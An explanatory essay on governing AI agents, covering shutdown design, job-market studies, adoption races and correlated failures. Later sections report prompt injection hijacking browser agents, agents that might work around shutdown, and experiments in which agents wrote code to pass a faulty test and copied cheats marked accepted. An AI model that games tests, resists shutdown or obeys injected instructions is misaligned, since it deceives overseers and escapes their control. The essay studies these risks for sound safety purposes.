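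Stopping an agent suddenly can leave a task half finished. In the paper's example, a user shuts down an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent only two of the invitations. The two recipients now expect a meeting that may never happen. The agent could prepare for this by setting up a small program that notifies the recipients if the agent stops. Fallback plans become harder to write as tasks become more complicated, and some may need a second agent to carry them out. Feng and colleagues ask whether an interrupted agent should abort at once or finish its current step, and how it should undo what it has already done.

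If the user is unable or unwilling to stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the operator of the data centre where it runs could do so, and either might bear some responsibility for significant harm they could have stopped. To act in time, they would need to know roughly what agents they were running, which again puts privacy at risk. The paper also suggests automatic shutdowns, similar to the circuit breakers that suspend trading on a stock exchange when prices plunge. A flood of new jobs from unknown accounts might trigger a shutdown.

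Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent at once or withdraw the product from use. These options are a poor substitute for interrupting one task, because a company may hesitate to shut down all its agents over a single mistake.

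Stopping an agent is also useful for ordinary errors. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that correcting an agent mid-task didn't get it back on track. The developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

A stop button is of little use if the agent works around it. Shavit and colleagues proposed making graceful shutdown on request an agent's primary goal, above its assigned task. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its own models that includes a similar rule. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways that people can understand. They must also treat any breach of the code as a failure. This addresses the concern that an AI system will go to dangerous lengths to finish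 a task.

The word "never" goes further than the white paper, which said that putting shutdown first might be infeasible when an agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency. Microsoft's rule is easier to test and doesn't let a model treat its own task as an exception. It also makes the outcome of an emergency depend on the judgment of the person who shuts the agent down. The draft is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), so there is no evidence yet of how well models will follow it.

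### Hijacked agents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it follows them as if they came from its user. Prompt injection is the main form of the hijacking that the seven practices leave out.

Prompt injection has become a practical problem, especially for agents that browse the web. Staufer and colleagues found documented vulnerabilities to it in two of the five browser agents they studied. In 2025, security researchers discovered that Perplexity's Comet could carry out commands from a malicious web page, and that certain web addresses could make it leak data from services the user had connected. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented sandbox or other containment for Comet. Seven of the 30 agents in their catalogue had documented defences against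 prompt injection.

Some of the paper's practices can still limit the damage. An agent that must ask before every payment will ask before a payment an attacker has requested, and an agent without access to a user's email can't leak it. Other practices are less dependable under attack. The agent's written reasoning may not mention the text that influenced it, and asking the user what they want helps only if the agent recognises that something is in doubt.

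## Effects on jobs and society that the practices cannot prevent

Shavit and colleagues did not expect good practice by each developer, deployer and user to be enough. Some harm comes from the combined use of many agents and from how people and companies respond to them, so no single party causes it or could have prevented it. They name four such indirect effects: lost jobs and unevenly shared benefits, races to adopt agents before they are reliable, shifts in the balance between attackers and defenders, and many agents failing together. The seven practices would help with part of this. For the rest, Shavit and colleagues suggest cooperation across the industry, measures by society as a whole and perhaps general requirements on the use of certain agents, but don't work out the details.

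### How "GPTs are GPTs" measured exposure

The white paper's discussion of jobs draws on Eloundou's research. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much US work language models could speed up. The title is a pun, because generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, may also be general-purpose technologies, like the steam engine.

The researchers started from O\*NET, a US database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks. They called a task exposed if AI could cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without lowering the quality of the result. Each task got one of three ratings:

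- No exposure, if the model would save little or no time or would make the result worse.
- Direct exposure, if the model alone, used through something like ChatGPT, could halve the time.
- Exposure with software, if the model alone could not halve the time but software built on top of it could.

Both people and GPT-4 did the rating. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. They mostly rated general work activities, such as "execute sales or other financial transactions", which the researchers then matched to tasks. GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation, using slightly different instructions.

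The human raters rated 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and GPT-4 rated 14% that way. A language model can't tell the time without other software, but Eloundou and colleagues wrote that "it's easy enough to give it a watch". With software included, the exposed share rose to 47% in the human ratings and 56% in GPT-4's. Most of the potential therefore depended on products that companies had yet to build or were only starting to sell.

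People and GPT-4 agreed more closely on how many tasks are exposed than on which ones. For direct exposure, they gave the same answer about 81% of the time. But two raters who picked 15% and 14% of the tasks at random would agree about 75% of the time, because both would leave most tasks unmarked. With software included, agreement was 82%, against about 50% by chance. The larger estimate, which includes software, is therefore a better-supported guide to which tasks are exposed, even though it relies on more guesswork about future products.

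Exposure was generally higher in better-paid jobs. In jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, such as database administration and graphic design, the average human rating was 47%, with tasks that need extra software counted at half weight. In jobs that need little preparation, such as dishwashing, it was 6%.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their method. The raters knew language models well but not most of the occupations, and they usually judged an activity without seeing whose job it was. For example, an online merchant and a casino cashier both execute financial transactions, but the cashier does it in person. The 50% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Most importantly, exposure doesn't show what an employer will do with the time saved. A firm whose staff work twice as fast could serve twice as many customers or cut half its staff. Eloundou and colleagues don't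 predict which will happen, or how soon companies would adopt the technology.

### From tools to agents

Shavit and colleagues extend this reasoning from software to agents. Older AI systems do well at some routine work, but an agent that can adapt to unexpected conditions, gather context and adjust to a user's preferences makes more tasks "routine" enough for AI to assist with or take over. They compare this to the effect of giving a model tools, but they don't estimate how many tasks this would add.

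The earlier figures probably include some of the effect already, since an agent is largely a language model with software around it. Agents more clearly change the kind of exposure. The 2023 measure counts a task that a person can finish in half the time the same as one that nobody needs to do any more, but the difference is considerable for the person employed to do it.

Shavit and colleagues say agents could displace a large number of workers, either by automating their jobs completely or by making their skills less rare, which would leave them employed but easier to replace. Agents could also raise productivity and growth, improve education and help people train for new jobs. Small firms could get expertise they can't afford to hire, but Shavit and colleagues aren't sure this would offset the advantages of large firms, which can pay to run more agents and may have private data to train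 them on. People without digital skills or access to the technology could fall behind, although agents might also narrow that gap, as smartphones did for internet access. The paper's authors don't predict whether the benefits will outweigh the harms, and they call for active policy to share the benefits.

### OpenAI's jobs framework

By 2026 OpenAI itself considered exposure "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs AI would disrupt first. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for the company, Richmond (2026) keeps the exposure ratings from "GPTs are GPTs" but also considers how much more of a service people would buy if it became cheaper, and whether the job needs a person for legal, physical or personal reasons. Court reporters, for example, are among the most exposed occupations, but in most US jurisdictions a human must still certify the transcript.

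Suppose AI cuts both the labour needed for each unit of a service and its price by 10%. If customers buy 15% more, employment rises by about 3.5%, because $0.9 \times 1.15 = 1.035$. If they buy only 4% more, employment falls by about 6%. Richmond lists software developers and graphic designers among the occupations where demand responds most to price, and teachers among those where it responds little.

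US jobs fall into four groups based on these considerations. The last two columns show the average share of working time spent on exposed tasks, and the share for which OpenAI found matching ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025.

| Group | Share of jobs | What puts a job in the group | Exposed time | Time with matching ChatGPT use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | High exposure, little need for a person, too little extra demand | 90.0% | 23.8% |
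| Will reorganise | 24% | High exposure, strong need for a person, too little extra demand | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Grow with AI | 12% | High exposure, enough extra demand to support jobs | 72.4% | 22.7% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear pressure in one direction | 27.4% | 6.4% |

Richmond treats the usage figures as support for the framework because people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the first group as in jobs under less pressure. But the first group also has more than three times as much exposed time as the last, and use as a proportion of exposed time is fairly similar in all four groups, between 22% and 31%. The usage data therefore mostly confirm that people use AI where it can help, which one could have predicted from exposure alone.

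The other inputs are also uncertain. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 models to judge which jobs need a person and to estimate how demand would respond to price. The need for a person could decrease as robots improve or preferences change. Richmond accepts these limits and says the groups show where pressure may appear but do not forecast job losses.

So far, unemployment has not risen more in the groups highly exposed to AI. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three highly exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the group where Richmond expects the least change. This is fair evidence against mass layoffs caused by AI up to early 2026. It is weaker evidence about people starting out, because the calculation groups unemployed people by their most recent job and so leaves out graduates who have never had one.

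### The missing office jobs

A November 2026 report suggests that AI's effect on jobs may fall on people starting their careers. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* with RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers found that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers never hired the missing workers. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

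The researchers caution that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, and many companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic later cut back. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) also pointed out in February that the core office sectors began cutting jobs long before advances in AI threatened wider losses. In April 2023, GPT-4 was a month old and the agents in the white paper were still mostly hypothetical, so AI may have deepened or prolonged the decline but did not start it.

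The US Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (September 2026) gives stronger evidence of an effect on newcomers. Among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying sectors. Because these losses are for the most exposed graduates, they are more direct evidence about AI than a nationwide shortfall is. But many of these majors probably lead to the office sectors that over-hired in the pandemic, so the effects of AI and over-hiring are hard to separate.

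The AI industry has ties to some of this research. Richmond's report comes from OpenAI, and RAISE US's partners include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Boak (2026) in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. These ties don't justify dismissing the findings, but they make the Census Bureau's work more valuable.

Overall, the evidence fits a milder version of the white paper's warning, in which experienced workers mostly keep their jobs but fewer beginners are hired. None of the seven practices would address this, because an employer has less reason to hire a junior analyst when an agent can do the work, even if the agent works safely, keeps full records and can be shut down.

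### Races to adopt, and attackers against defenders

The other three effects concern safety more directly. In an adoption race, companies or governments start using agents before checking them properly, because they fear their rivals will get ahead. Shavit and colleagues imagine agents that write code very quickly but occasionally leave serious security flaws in it. One software company believes a competitor is using these agents without human review to release features faster, so it does the same to protect its market share. Every company's code ends up open to attack, though each would have preferred to go more slowly.

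The agents in this example work well on average, so a company can skip the checks for months without visible harm. A company that keeps checking bears the cost immediately, and telling it about best practices won't reduce that cost. An enforceable baseline could remove the disadvantage by imposing the same cost on competitors. Accountability for harm would also encourage checking, if the company expected its victims to trace a breach to the unchecked code.

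The balance between attack and defence depends on which side's work agents can automate more easily. In cybersecurity, people still do much of the work of spotting and answering attacks. They can keep up because attacks also require human work, which limits how many there are. Shavit and colleagues give two scenarios. If agents automate the attacker's work but not the defender's, attacks could grow far beyond what human defenders can handle. If agents make monitoring and response cheaper than new attacks, defence becomes easier. The paper doesn't predict which will happen, but it recommends investing early in technology that favours defenders. The agents that companies install also give attackers new targets.

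In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks. The first scenario would start with such a rise, but a rise alone doesn't show that the scenario is happening, because defenders with better tools might stop a larger share of the attacks. Careful deployers have limited influence over attackers, since criminals won't follow good practice.

### Many agents failing together

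Agents that share a model or similar training data can fail in the same way at the same time. An input that corrupts one model often corrupts others with similar training, and a power or internet outage can stop many agents at once. Shavit and colleagues think the danger is greater with agents than with other AI systems because people give agents more power and agents can pass errors to one another.

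"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and which keeps a few staff to handle those cases. With 10,000 applications, about 100 go to staff. If the failures are independent, the number will nearly always be between 70 and 130, so a team that can handle 130 seems large enough. But a fault that takes down every copy of the chatbot would send the staff all 10,000 applications, about 77 times what they can handle. The company's normal records would not reveal this risk, so an employee who asked for more staff would have trouble justifying the cost. Over time, the people who knew how to assess a loan by hand may also leave or lose the skill.

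In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how one kind of misbehaviour spreads from agent to agent. The 17 experiments used about 20,000 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to pass it.

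Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The cheating carried over to a second problem within the same conversation, but largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

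Catching cheats did not fully prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then saw it cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted.

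Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. No agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem.

The experiments are limited because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. Fourteen of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model tested, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mixing models might therefore slow the spread, but relying on one company's models for this would be risky. Vaid cites Hu and colleagues, who found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often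 than a GPT model did.

The results show limits of two of the white paper's practices, testing and automatic monitoring. A deployer who tested the main OpenAI model alone would have seen a 7% cheating rate and could have missed how the same model behaves in a team. Automatic monitoring can catch nearly every cheat and still leave the example visible to the next agent. When one company runs the whole team, it can control both problems. Vaid recommends testing models with other agents' graded work in view, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. When agents from different companies read and build on each other's work, no single deployer can take these steps for all of them.
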